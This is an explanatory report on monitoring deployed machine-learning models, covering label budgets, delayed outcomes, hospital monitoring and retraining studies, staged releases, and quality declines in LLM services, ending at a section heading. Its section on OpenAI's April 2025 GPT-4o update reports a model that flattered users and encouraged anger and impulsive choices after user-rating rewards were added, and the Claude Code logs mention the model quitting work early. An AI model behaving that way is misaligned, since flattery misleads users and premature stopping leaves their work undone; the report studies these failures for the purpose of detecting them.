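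To compare a new version of a model with the old one, an operator needs labels only for the cases where the two versions disagree, because on the rest they are either both right or both wrong. If they disagree on 0.5% of cases, their accuracy can't differ by more than half a percentage point, so an operator who can tolerate a one-point drop needs no labels. In tests reported in *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026), 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. Where labels were necessary, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases at random. But this comparison can't reveal a decline that affects both versions equally.

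An operator can also label few cases in normal times and many when something looks wrong. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, notes that an operator who labels every hundredth case can wait 99 cases after a change before learning anything about it. Cao proves that operators who use only earlier labels to decide when to label cannot avoid a wait of this order. An operator who also monitors the inputs can end the wait sooner by labelling intensively when they change.

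The alarm should still depend on labels. Cao applied a model that predicts incomes in California, where its error rate was 17.1%, to other places. The inputs shifted by similar amounts in Washington, DC, and South Dakota, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in one and rose to 27.8% in the other. Using inputs as a trigger can also lead to unnecessary labeling, because Cao's method requested nearly every label after a harmless shift. Cao therefore adds a schedule based on earlier labels, which can catch changes that leave the inputs the same.

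### Outcomes that arrive late or never

All these methods can go wrong if the labeled cases aren't typical. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose it approves 70% of applicants and wants to know whether its model is wrong about more than 10% of all applicants. The model is wrong about 12% of approved applicants, or 8.4% of all applicants. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 8.4%, if every refusal was correct, to 38.4%, if every refused applicant would have repaid.

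More labels from approved loans can't narrow that range. Cao proves that if only some kinds of case can ever have labels, an operator can establish that the overall error rate is above a limit only when errors among those cases alone are enough to push the overall rate above it. Here, the model would have to be wrong about more than 14.3% of approved applicants. The operator might never detect that a model had started to refuse many good borrowers.

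The lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. With 300 such loans, it could estimate the error rate among refused applicants to within about 5 percentage points, and the overall rate to within about 1.5. It would lose money on some of those loans but learn about errors it otherwise can't observe. A payment company that blocks suspected fraud has the same problem and could let a few small payments through.

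Late labels can also be misleading, because some outcomes show up sooner than others. Suppose 15% of a lender's three-year loans default, evenly over the three years. After one year, 50 of 1,000 loans have defaulted and perhaps another 50 have been repaid early. If the lender counts only the loans with a known outcome, the default rate looks like 50%. In breast screening, early labels miss more than half of the cancers, so the cancer rate looks too low.

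A fairer comparison uses the same waiting time for every loan. The lender can compare the share of new loans that default within 12 months with the same figure for older loans. It then has to wait a year for each label, so a CUSUM chart that needs 10 weeks of labels would detect a decline after about 62 weeks. A three-month default rate would be faster but would miss borrowers who default later. The review by Rotalinti and colleagues lists reliable detection with sparse or delayed labels as an unsolved problem.

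### Who decides how large a decline matters

Statistical methods can test whether a decline exceeds a tolerance, but they can't determine what the tolerance should be. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend setting thresholds in advance according to the harm a decline could do, with one level for a warning and a higher one for action. They suggest measures such as AUROC, calibration error and the number of patients whose treatment would change. They give no standard figures, because a small change in one setting may do more harm than a large one in another. A screening programme might tolerate extra false positives, for example, while a small rise in missed cases could be dangerous in an emergency department.

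They want legal and policy experts involved as well as doctors and engineers, since a decline that affects one group of patients may be unlawful even if average performance barely changes. They also accept that thresholds may have to change as the consequences become clearer. That is reasonable, but operators should record the reason for any change, because otherwise they could avoid ever acting on an alarm by loosening the threshold after it goes off.

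According to the review, new regulatory guidance makes manufacturers mainly responsible for monitoring medical AI, while regulators check that they do. If manufacturers also choose the tolerance, they have a conflict of interest, because doubling it cuts the number of labels they need to roughly a quarter, while patients bear most of the harm from the errors it allows. A small tolerance can mean a long delay. At 100 labels a week, a clinic with a tolerance of one point would need more than a year to collect enough labels for a single test. Hospitals and regulators therefore have good reason to ask for both the tolerance and the expected detection delay before they approve a monitoring plan.

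## Which monitoring and retraining practices work in daily use?

The most detailed public record of a hospital monitoring its own model comes from the Mayo Clinic, and nearly all the faults recorded there were broken data feeds, server problems and software changes. There is much less evidence that routine monitoring catches gradual decline. The evidence for retraining is better. In simulations on years of hospital records, it reduced the average error in bed forecasts by nearly half in one study and by two thirds in another.

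### A referral system at Stanford

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the three-part monitoring scheme in use at Stanford Health Care. System integrity covers whether a system is running and receiving its data, performance covers whether its outputs are accurate, and impact covers whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. A written plan specifies when each measure is reviewed, who must act if it changes, and what that person should do. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that they lacked this kind of instruction.

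One of Stanford's systems looks for patients who might benefit from seeing a specialist. Keyes (2025), the scheme's lead author, describes it in the talk *Trust but verify*. A language model receives the specialist's criteria and a patient's clinical notes, then recommends for or against an appointment and cites evidence from the notes. A clinician reads the recommendation and evidence and decides, and the hospital records whether the clinician agreed with the model.

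For integrity, staff check that the notes reach the model and that its answer reaches the clinician promptly. For performance, they track how often clinicians disagree with the model. If disagreement rises, the data science team looks for a cause, such as a change in how doctors write their notes, and may revise the model's instructions. For impact, Stanford tracks measures tied to each system's purpose. Keyes doesn't name the measures for this system, but an obvious one would be the share of referred patients whom the specialist goes on to treat.

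Using clinicians' disagreement with the model as a label takes little extra work, because they have to make the decision anyway. But the label is imperfect, because clinicians see the model's argument first and may be swayed by it. Disagreement could fall because the model has improved or because busy clinicians have stopped checking. Stanford also has test sets in which clinicians judge cases without seeing a recommendation, and it runs them when new language models come out. Keyes mentions 100 patients as a typical size. By the NIST sample-size formula, 100 cases can reliably reveal a fall in accuracy from 90% to about 82%, but not a smaller one.

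The talk gives one example of a problem that monitoring caught. A program splits text written by Stanford's language models into individual claims, and another model checks each claim against the patient's notes. The August 2025 report showed that GPT-4o mini, by then an ageing OpenAI model, made unsupported claims much more often than the other models in use, and data scientists recommended dropping it. Keyes does not say whether the problem affected any patient or how long it had existed, so the model may have been equally unreliable from the start.

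The third part of the scheme matters because an accurate model can be useless. In May 2025 Stanford launched a model that flags patients who may have undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. According to *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025), flagged patients answer questions about their symptoms. If they have any, their family doctor receives a notice and may refer them for a blood-flow test. If patients stopped answering the questions, the model would be as accurate as before, but it would no longer lead to any tests.

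### Two short checks a week at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic's Control Tower model estimates which patients in two Minnesota hospitals need palliative care. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model's developers built a monitoring website in six months and then used it for two years. Four analysts took monthly turns checking the site every Monday and Thursday. A check took 5 to 10 minutes if nothing was wrong, which adds up to 9 to 17 hours a year.

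The website compares the predicted risks and each of the model's 126 inputs from the last two weeks with those from the training data. It also shows missing values and the number of predictions per day. An input's chart turns red if a statistical test finds a change at the 5% level. With 126 inputs, about six charts would be red by chance if nothing had changed. The website therefore shows how much each input matters to the model, so that analysts can decide which changes to investigate first. They still disagreed about how large a change had to be to matter, and settled such questions by email.

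Faust and colleagues list 14 faults from August 2019 to May 2023. Thirteen involved servers, databases, data feeds or software changes. In one, a nightly database update ran late and caused errors in the morning's scores. In another, a reorganised table of diagnosis codes broke the program that read it. The review of outages at Google found a similar pattern, but Faust and colleagues sampled their faults from emails between the data scientists and the IT staff, which would naturally be about IT faults.

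The remaining fault was a change in the inputs. Analysts noticed that troponin tests were gradually becoming rarer in the data. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for the test, and the model didn't recognise it. In July 2021 the team linked the new code to the old input, which fixed the problem without retraining. Faust and colleagues do not report when the new code came into use, so the detection delay is unknown. Any effect on patients is also unknown.

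Finding a fault quickly helps little if nobody is available to fix it. IT staff normally fixed infrastructure faults the same day, but after the hospital furloughed some of them during the pandemic, repairs took up to a week. Ward staff therefore needed to know whether they could trust the scores in the meantime. A yellow warning meant they should use their discretion, for example because the scores were a day old. A red warning meant they should stop using the model, for example because an input was missing altogether.

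The programme's main weakness was that it lacked data on outcomes. The team had planned a data feed showing which patients received palliative care, but dropped it as other work came up. The platform therefore couldn't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the inputs stayed the same. Without outcomes, it is also hard to interpret the rise in average predicted risk of 0.005% a day, which Faust and colleagues call functionally small. The rise is trivial if they mean a relative increase, but if they mean percentage points, it comes to about 3.7 points over two years, which is a lot for a model that gives most patients a risk near zero.

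### Correcting shifts in Toronto

The Toronto study went further than Mayo's programme by also testing ways to correct a model after a harmful shift. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that Subasri and colleagues detected the changes in blood tests that preceded a fall in AUROC and adapted the model in two ways. They used transfer learning, which adjusts an existing model to new data and so needs fewer new cases than training from scratch, and drift-triggered updating, which retrains the model only when the detector finds a shift.

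This study used stored records rather than live monitoring on the wards, so it can't show how long staff would have taken to respond to an alarm or how much their time would have cost. The model predicted death within two weeks, so a hospital could learn the true outcomes 14 days after each prediction. An alarm that doesn't need labels would therefore warn staff at most about two weeks sooner, compared with three years in breast screening.

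### Common practices and tested ones

Few hospitals have programmes as organised as these. IHI, a US organisation that works on healthcare quality, reports that most rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* likewise found mostly ad hoc methods in its interviews. Cost is one reason. Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by a hypothetical 20%. Routine checks could cost far less. At Mayo's pace, checking a hospital's 50 models would take between a quarter and half of one full-time job, although building the tools and investigating faults would take much longer.

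Most monitoring methods have no published test in live use. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, of which 37 were academic and 57 were company blogs, tool manuals and similar material. Of the 78 that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 evaluated it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live production. The review had already excluded methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used, so purely academic proposals don't explain the shortage of live tests. A method without a published evaluation may still work, but an operator has little basis for choosing it over another.

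Software commonly handles the early steps of monitoring, such as collecting measurements, detecting problems and sending alerts, but people still do much of the work of setting up the monitors, finding causes and deciding what to do. Most methods focus on the prediction step, and none of the 94 sources covers a whole system from data feed to final decision. This gap matters because faults can start before the prediction step, as at Mayo, where the troponin fault came from the laboratory's codes and first appeared in the model's inputs.

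Checks on the format and completeness of incoming data are among the more mature tools. Naveed and colleagues cite TensorFlow Data Validation, which learns the expected fields and values and flags departures at industrial scale. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that monitoring was more useful when hospitals had linked it to a remedy, such as recalibrating the model, replacing it, or finding the root cause and checking again after the update. The reviewers drew this theme from many different studies. It is plausible, but the review reports no trial comparing hospitals with and without such a link.

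Vanderbilt University Medical Center has its own monitoring system, VAMOS. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that the VAMOS team is also running randomised trials, including one of an AI tool meant to prevent blood clots in hospital patients. Unlike a chart of a tool's inputs, a trial can show whether the tool helps patients.

### How often to retrain

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 133,814 emergency visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. The model estimated each patient's chance of admission from the details a nurse records on arrival. Adding up these chances gives a forecast of how many beds the hospital will need. The researchers then ran the model on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023 as if it were in use.

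| Retraining | AUROC | Average daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.875 | 7.42 |
| Every six months | 0.893 | 4.02 |
| Every three months | 0.892 | 4.48 |

The hospital admitted about 62 patients a day, so the frozen model's forecasts were off by about 12% and those of the model retrained every six months by about 6%. Forecasts for a single day were probably worse, because overestimates on some days evidently offset underestimates on others in this measure. The bed error on the training data was only 0.035, which is far too small to be a typical daily error.

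Retraining every three months brought no further gain, as the two schedules' results differed by no more than chance could explain on any measure the researchers compared. One likely reason is that each retraining used all the earlier data. By 2022, a new quarter made up only about 4% of the training data, so adding it sooner could hardly change the model. Bed errors rose over the six years even with retraining, and Williams and colleagues suggest trying shorter training windows to give recent patients more influence.

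The same lead researchers tested more schedules at Perth Children's Hospital in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). They used 409,307 visits from July 2018 to June 2024, with the first year for training and the other five for testing. The table shows seven of the ten versions.

| Retraining | AUROC | Average daily bed error |
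|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining. Retraining every two months was significantly worse, but only by about a third of a bed, at a hospital that admitted around 38 children a day. The two studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest. The first recommends retraining at least every six months and the second at least monthly, but the first did not test intervals shorter than three months. At the children's hospital too, retraining every three months was no better than every six.

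Williams and colleagues point out that monthly retraining needs a quarter of the computing that weekly retraining does. The difference is small here because one retraining took about five minutes on four powerful chips, so the weekly schedule would take roughly four hours a year. In live use, the greater burden of weekly retraining would be checking about 50 new versions a year instead of 12.

Both simulations come from one city and cover the pandemic. Nobody acted on the forecasts, so the feedback loops that retraining can cause could not appear. Admission labels also arrive unusually quickly, because a hospital knows within a day or so whether it admitted a patient. Weekly retraining would achieve little for a model whose labels take three years to arrive.

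### Why the bed forecasts failed while the ranking held

A model's bed forecasts can be wrong without any change in its AUROC, because a forecast depends on the sum of the patients' probabilities and AUROC depends only on their order. Errors in the same direction add up in that sum instead of cancelling out. In 2024 the children's hospital saw about 184 patients a day, and the frozen model's forecasts were off by 10.6 beds, mostly because it predicted too few admissions. An error of that size means the predicted probabilities were about 5.8 percentage points too low on average. Subtracting 5.8 points from every child's probability would not change their order, so the AUROC would stay the same.

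The Brier score, an average of squared errors, also gives little warning of such a problem. It was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 with none, although the bed error had tripled. Most of the score comes from uncertainty that no model can remove. If a child has a 20% chance of admission and the model correctly predicts 20%, the expected score is still 0.16. Making every prediction 5.8 percentage points too low adds only about 0.003 (0.058²) to the expected score.

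The real change was less uniform than this. The frozen model underestimated admissions most among the children it rated as higher risk. It also became worse at ranking children by risk, and its AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Williams and colleagues found concept drift, meaning that the link between admission and inputs such as triage priority and main complaint had changed. Operators who need totals, such as bed managers, should therefore track the error in those totals.

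### Recalibrating, refitting or replacing

Recalibration is the smallest repair. The operator keeps the model and corrects its probabilities, usually on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)):

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

The operator chooses a and b to fit recent outcomes. In the earlier example where better treatment halved every patient's risk, a = −0.98 and b = 0.90 turn predictions of 10% and 30% into the correct 5% and 15%. A small sample is often enough because there are only two numbers to estimate. The patients' ranking by predicted risk stays the same as long as b is positive.

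| Update | What changes | New labels needed | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Two numbers that correct every prediction | Few | None |
| Refitting | Everything the model has learned | Many | May improve |
| Combining old and new models | The new model and the weight each one gets | Fewer than refitting alone | May improve |
| Replacement | The type of model, its inputs or its supplier | Enough for a full local test | May improve or get worse |

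For the loan models described earlier, recalibration removed most of the error in the probabilities, while new models hardly improved the ranking. Neither Perth study tested recalibration alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain from retraining required a new model. Recalibration could probably have corrected much of the error in the children's hospital's bed predictions, but it couldn't have restored the lost AUROC. A month of visits there, about 5,600, is enough to estimate the average error to within about one percentage point, or less than two beds a day.

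A refitted model can learn new relationships, but if it is trained only on recent data, it may fit chance patterns that don't hold in new data. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, compared several versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in hospital patients in Kansas. They trained the original on data from 2010 and 2011. For each year from 2012 to 2017, they trained a new model on that year's data and tested both. Refitting improved AUROC in nearly all cases, by at most 0.051, and the gain tended to grow as the original got older.

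Combining two models worked even better, beating the refitted model in every comparison. The researchers gave the original model some extra training on the new data, trained a separate model on the new data alone, and used a simple formula to weight each model's predictions.

These gains are probably larger than a hospital would see, because the researchers trained and tested each new model on different patients from the same year. A hospital updating its model in January 2015 wouldn't yet have the outcomes for 2015, so it would have to train on 2014 data, which wouldn't reflect any changes since then. The Perth simulations avoided this problem by training only on earlier patients.

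Replacing a model makes sense when the model itself is the problem, as with the first version of Epic's sepsis model. But the new model needs new thresholds and a new local test, and staff have to get used to it.

### When retraining learns from a fault

Some operators let software retrain a model whenever its data change. Mayo's team considered continuous retraining and saw a risk that if a laboratory code went missing, the model could learn a false meaning for the gap, when the right response was to fix the data feed.

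Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a troponin test, and 20% of them go on to have a heart attack. Doctors saw no reason to test the other 800, and only 2% of those patients have a heart attack. A model can learn that a missing test means low risk. A new laboratory code then makes half of the tests disappear from the data, so 900 patients seem to have had no test, and 36 of them, or 4%, have a heart attack.

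| Patients | True risk | Original model during the fault | Retrained model during the fault | Retrained model after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tested, result visible | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 tested, result lost | 20% | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| 800 not tested | 2% | 2% | 4% | 4% |

The original model predicts half as many heart attacks as occur among the 900 patients, so an operator who checks calibration could notice the fault. Retraining corrects the average and removes that warning, but the 100 patients whose results went missing still appear to be at low risk. When someone repairs the feed, the retrained model predicts twice the true risk for the 800 untested patients.

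Faust and colleagues advise checking the data feed for faults before retraining, and retraining only on a planned schedule or after a large and lasting loss of performance. They would also want each new version tested during continuous retraining, since a model can forget something useful or learn something false. The test should include data from before any fault began or cases that staff have checked by hand, because a model trained on faulty data can score well on data with the same fault.

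### Releasing a new version and taking it back

Even a carefully tested update can fail on live data, so operators often release it in stages. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In a shadow release, also known as parallel running, the new version receives live inputs alongside the old one, but nobody acts on its answers. In a canary release, the new version handles a small share of real cases. In both, the operator decides in advance which results would justify a full release and which would mean a rollback to the old version.

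A shadow release takes computing and staff time but exposes nobody to the new version's errors. Google's team used one to discover that the threshold for its breast-screening system in London was wrong. Seeing how staff react to the new version requires a canary release, which exposes some people to its errors.

A canary release limits the harm from a bad update but doesn't speed up its detection. In the earlier example of a hospital with 2,000 patients a week, a rise in the error rate took 10 weeks to detect and caused about 600 extra errors. If a new version had caused the rise, and the hospital had used it for only 5% of patients and labelled all of their cases, detection would still have taken 10 weeks, but there would have been about 30 extra errors.

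The people on duty also need to know who may order a rollback. *AI Application Operations* recommends runbooks, written instructions that name the person responsible and give the steps for assessing a fault and returning to an earlier version. It also recommends recording each response with the alarm that prompted it, so the operator can later see which alarms were useful.

Rollback works only if the update caused the problem and the old version still works. In April 2023 an accidental code change altered the format of Control Tower's data and caused errors, and the natural remedy for a fault like that is to restore the earlier code. Rollback would not have fixed the troponin fault, because the laboratory would have kept using its new code. The old version may also have degraded since the operator decided to replace it, so an operator who wants a safe fallback has to keep monitoring it after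 the new version takes over. In some cases it is safer to switch the model off and have staff work without it.

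## How do services built on large language models get worse, and who finds out?

A hospital that runs its own model can decide when to update it or return to the old version. Companies that build on a large language model usually rent it from a provider, which can change the service without changing its name. OpenAI and Anthropic both released changes that made their products worse, OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in March and April 2026. Most of the companies' own tests had looked good, and user complaints helped both discover the problems.

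### What can change behind one name

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The provider runs the model with other software, and a change to any part of this system can affect the answers. Several of the examples below come from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

| Part | What can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
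| Model | The provider trains it further, compresses it or swaps it for another | In January 2026 the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one |
| Instructions | The standing text that the model receives before the user's message (the system prompt) | In three incidents in 2025, the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered instructions |
| Effort | How much working the model writes out before it answers, often called thinking | Anthropic lowered a default setting in March 2026 |
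| Memory | How much of the earlier conversation the model receives | A bug in the same product deleted the model's earlier thinking |
| Serving software | The programs and chips that run the model | In 2025 bugs at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their worst, and went undetected for weeks |

A service can also get worse when nobody changes it, because the model's knowledge ages. A model that learned version 3 of a programming library may keep writing code for version 3 after version 4 has removed half the functions. This is concept drift, since the right answer to the same question has changed. A search tool helps if the model looks up the right things. Training on newer data also helps, but can change the model's behaviour in other ways. OpenAI combined "fresher data" with other improvements in the update described below, and thinks each of them may have contributed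 to the problem.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is an Anthropic product that uses a Claude model to read and edit a programmer's files. In early 2026 users began to complain that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect the API, which customers' programs use to send requests to the model.

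| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 (34 days) | Shorter waits | Users found the product less intelligent |
| Old thinking deleted after an hour's idleness | March 26 to April 10 (15 days) | Faster return to an idle session | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, and the model became forgetful |
| New instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 (4 days) | Less wordy output | Worse code |

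At least one of these changes was in effect on 41 of the 47 days between March 4 and April 20. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints had no common symptom or start date. Anthropic began to investigate in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort, the default introduced by the first change, gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. A notice in the product explained the new default. The change is better described as a bad decision, because Anthropic knew about the loss in quality but underestimated how much users would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* instead counts it among the problems that the tests failed to catch.

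The second change contained a bug. Anthropic meant to delete the old thinking once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it at every later turn too, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, a condition few tests reproduce. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from staff, and one of them, a display change, suppressed it in most of their sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

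The third change was an instruction to the model to write at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final answer. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

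The 3% figure is imprecise because Anthropic does not specify how many tests it ran, how many tasks each contained, or whether 3% means percentage points. If it ran 20 tests, one might show a drop by chance, although the same drop in two models makes that less likely. A drop this small is also easy to miss, because detecting a three-point drop can take hundreds of tasks, and a coding task can take a model many minutes.

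Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because of users, especially those who used the feedback command or posted reproducible examples. It plans to have more staff use the public version, run broad tests on every change to the instructions, and release risky changes gradually. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who reported that the instruction to be brief was still there after Anthropic said it had removed it, but this is only one person's account.

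### What one user's logs showed

While Anthropic was still investigating, a user published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files from January 30 to April 1, 2026. InfoQ credits the analysis to Stella Laurenzo. According to a copy that benvanik (2026) posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, Claude wrote it from one user's logs. The logs contain 234,760 actions, such as reading or editing a file.

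| Measure | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Anthropic's account partly supports this. A model run at lower effort would plausibly read fewer files before editing one, and Anthropic did lower the effort in early March. But most of the fall in reading came before that. The ratio had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first change on Anthropic's list. The typical length of the model's thinking had also fallen by an estimated 67% by late February, according to the analysis.

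An earlier reply from Anthropic fits the February decline better. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on the forum Hacker News that the company had launched Opus 4.6, a model that sets its own thinking time, on February 9. A commenter replying to another of his posts took that post as an admission that the model had sometimes set this time too low. If that is right, Anthropic's later account of the causes, which leaves out this change, is incomplete.

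The analysis instead attributes most of the loss of quality to a change in early March, when Claude Code stopped showing users the model's thinking. It argues that the two coincided. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display. The analysis's own estimates support that, because typical thinking was about 560 characters long at the start of March and about 600 after Claude Code had hidden all of it.

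The user's work also changed, and new projects and less supervision could account for some of the difference. In early March the user went from running one to three sessions at a time to five to ten or more, across ten projects, and monthly requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The good period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the later two. A script that caught the model trying to stop work early went off 173 times after March 8 and never before, but this is even weaker evidence, because the user wrote the script in response to that behaviour and it probably wasn't running earlier.

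The logs end six days after the second of Anthropic's three causes began and two weeks before the third, so InfoQ goes too far in concluding that the symptoms in them closely match all three. The logs are good evidence that the product behaved differently for one heavy user, but much weaker evidence about why.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and by the next day all users had it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

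OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April update made its model flatter users more. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

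Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. In this made-up example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of 20%, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.72 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.66 to 0.64. Each adjustment can look harmless until the order reverses. Training would then push the model towards flattery, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

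Before the release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who had the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the new version because of the favourable results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

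The A/B test was badly suited to finding this problem because it relied on users' ratings, preferences and usage, and similar ratings had helped cause the flattery. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well on it. This resembles the feedback loops in hospitals. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

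After watching early usage and users' reactions for two days, OpenAI could see by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the rollback followed widespread complaints. OpenAI recognised the problem within about three days, much faster than Anthropic. Everyone received the change at once, and users could easily show others an absurd compliment.

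### What each company could have measured

OpenAI could have tested for flattery before the release. It could have given the old and new versions a set of bad plans and false beliefs and counted how often each version endorsed them. If the rate had risen from 10% to 30%, about 50 prompts per version would have been enough to detect the increase reliably. The company was already researching related behaviour, such as mirroring the user, but had not made this work part of the release process. Someone would still have had to decide when encouragement becomes flattery, which is harder to judge than whether a program runs.

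Anthropic could have detected its memory bug without judging the quality of responses. A test could have left a session idle for an hour, resumed it for several turns and checked that the requests still included the earlier thinking. The bug also made the service reprocess text that it would normally have kept in temporary storage, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of how often the service reprocessed text might have revealed the bug before anyone complained about forgetfulness.

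The broader set of tests already existed, so Anthropic could have run it on the instruction to be brief before the release instead of afterwards. Testing had already shown the loss from lowering the effort, but not whether users would accept it. Anthropic could have found out by giving half of them the new default and comparing how often each half had to correct the model's work. Asking users which version they liked would have been less useful, as OpenAI's experience shows.

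### How much do complaints prove?

Users were right about both products, but people also complain about services that haven't changed. Suppose a million people each give a service 20 tasks a week and it fails at 10% of them. An average user sees two failures, but about 43,000 people will see five or more by chance, and some of them will conclude that the service has got worse. If the failure rate rises to 13%, about 108,000 people will see five or more. One person's bad week is therefore almost no evidence of a decline, but a sudden doubling of complaints is a useful signal to anyone who knows the normal rate of complaints, which is usually only the provider.

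In 2023 many users believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 had gotten worse, and one study seemed to confirm it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the model's March and June versions. Accuracy on questions about whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of programming answers that ran without edits and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

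*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the first version of the study, argues that the study confused ability with behaviour. A model may be able to do something but not do it in response to a particular prompt. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, Chen and colleagues found in their revised paper that the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The test had only 50 problems, so some of that gain could be luck, but the result doesn't show that the model had got worse at programming.

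The original test of identifying primes was flawed because every number in it was prime. The response tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime". Neither seemed to do the arithmetic. The revised study used equal numbers of primes and non-primes and still found that accuracy fell to 51%, about what guessing would give. But the response had left out any number with a prime factor below 30, while about 95% of the non-primes in the study's range have one. The March version could therefore have scored well on the revised test by spotting easy cases such as even numbers.

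Some of the fall also came from the June version ignoring an instruction to reason step by step. Its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638 for the March version. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 60% and the June version 51%.

The response accepts that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would have seen its success rate fall from 52% to 10%. That is degradation, even though a few lines of code to strip out the marks would have fixed it. The distinction between behaviour and ability matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Other results improved, and James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

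More recent complaints about Google's Gemini have no measurements behind them. In November 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reported a poll of readers of the technology site Android Authority. The poll drew more than 1,200 votes. Over 60% of respondents said Gemini had got worse in recent months, and under 20% said it hadn't. Gemini may well have declined, but the poll can't establish that. Readers chose whether to vote, and the site had recently covered claims that Gemini was getting "dumber". Without an earlier poll to compare, nobody knows how many would have said the same if nothing had changed. People also notice more of a service's faults as they use it more, and one reader was comparing Gemini with a rival product.

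### Fixed test sets

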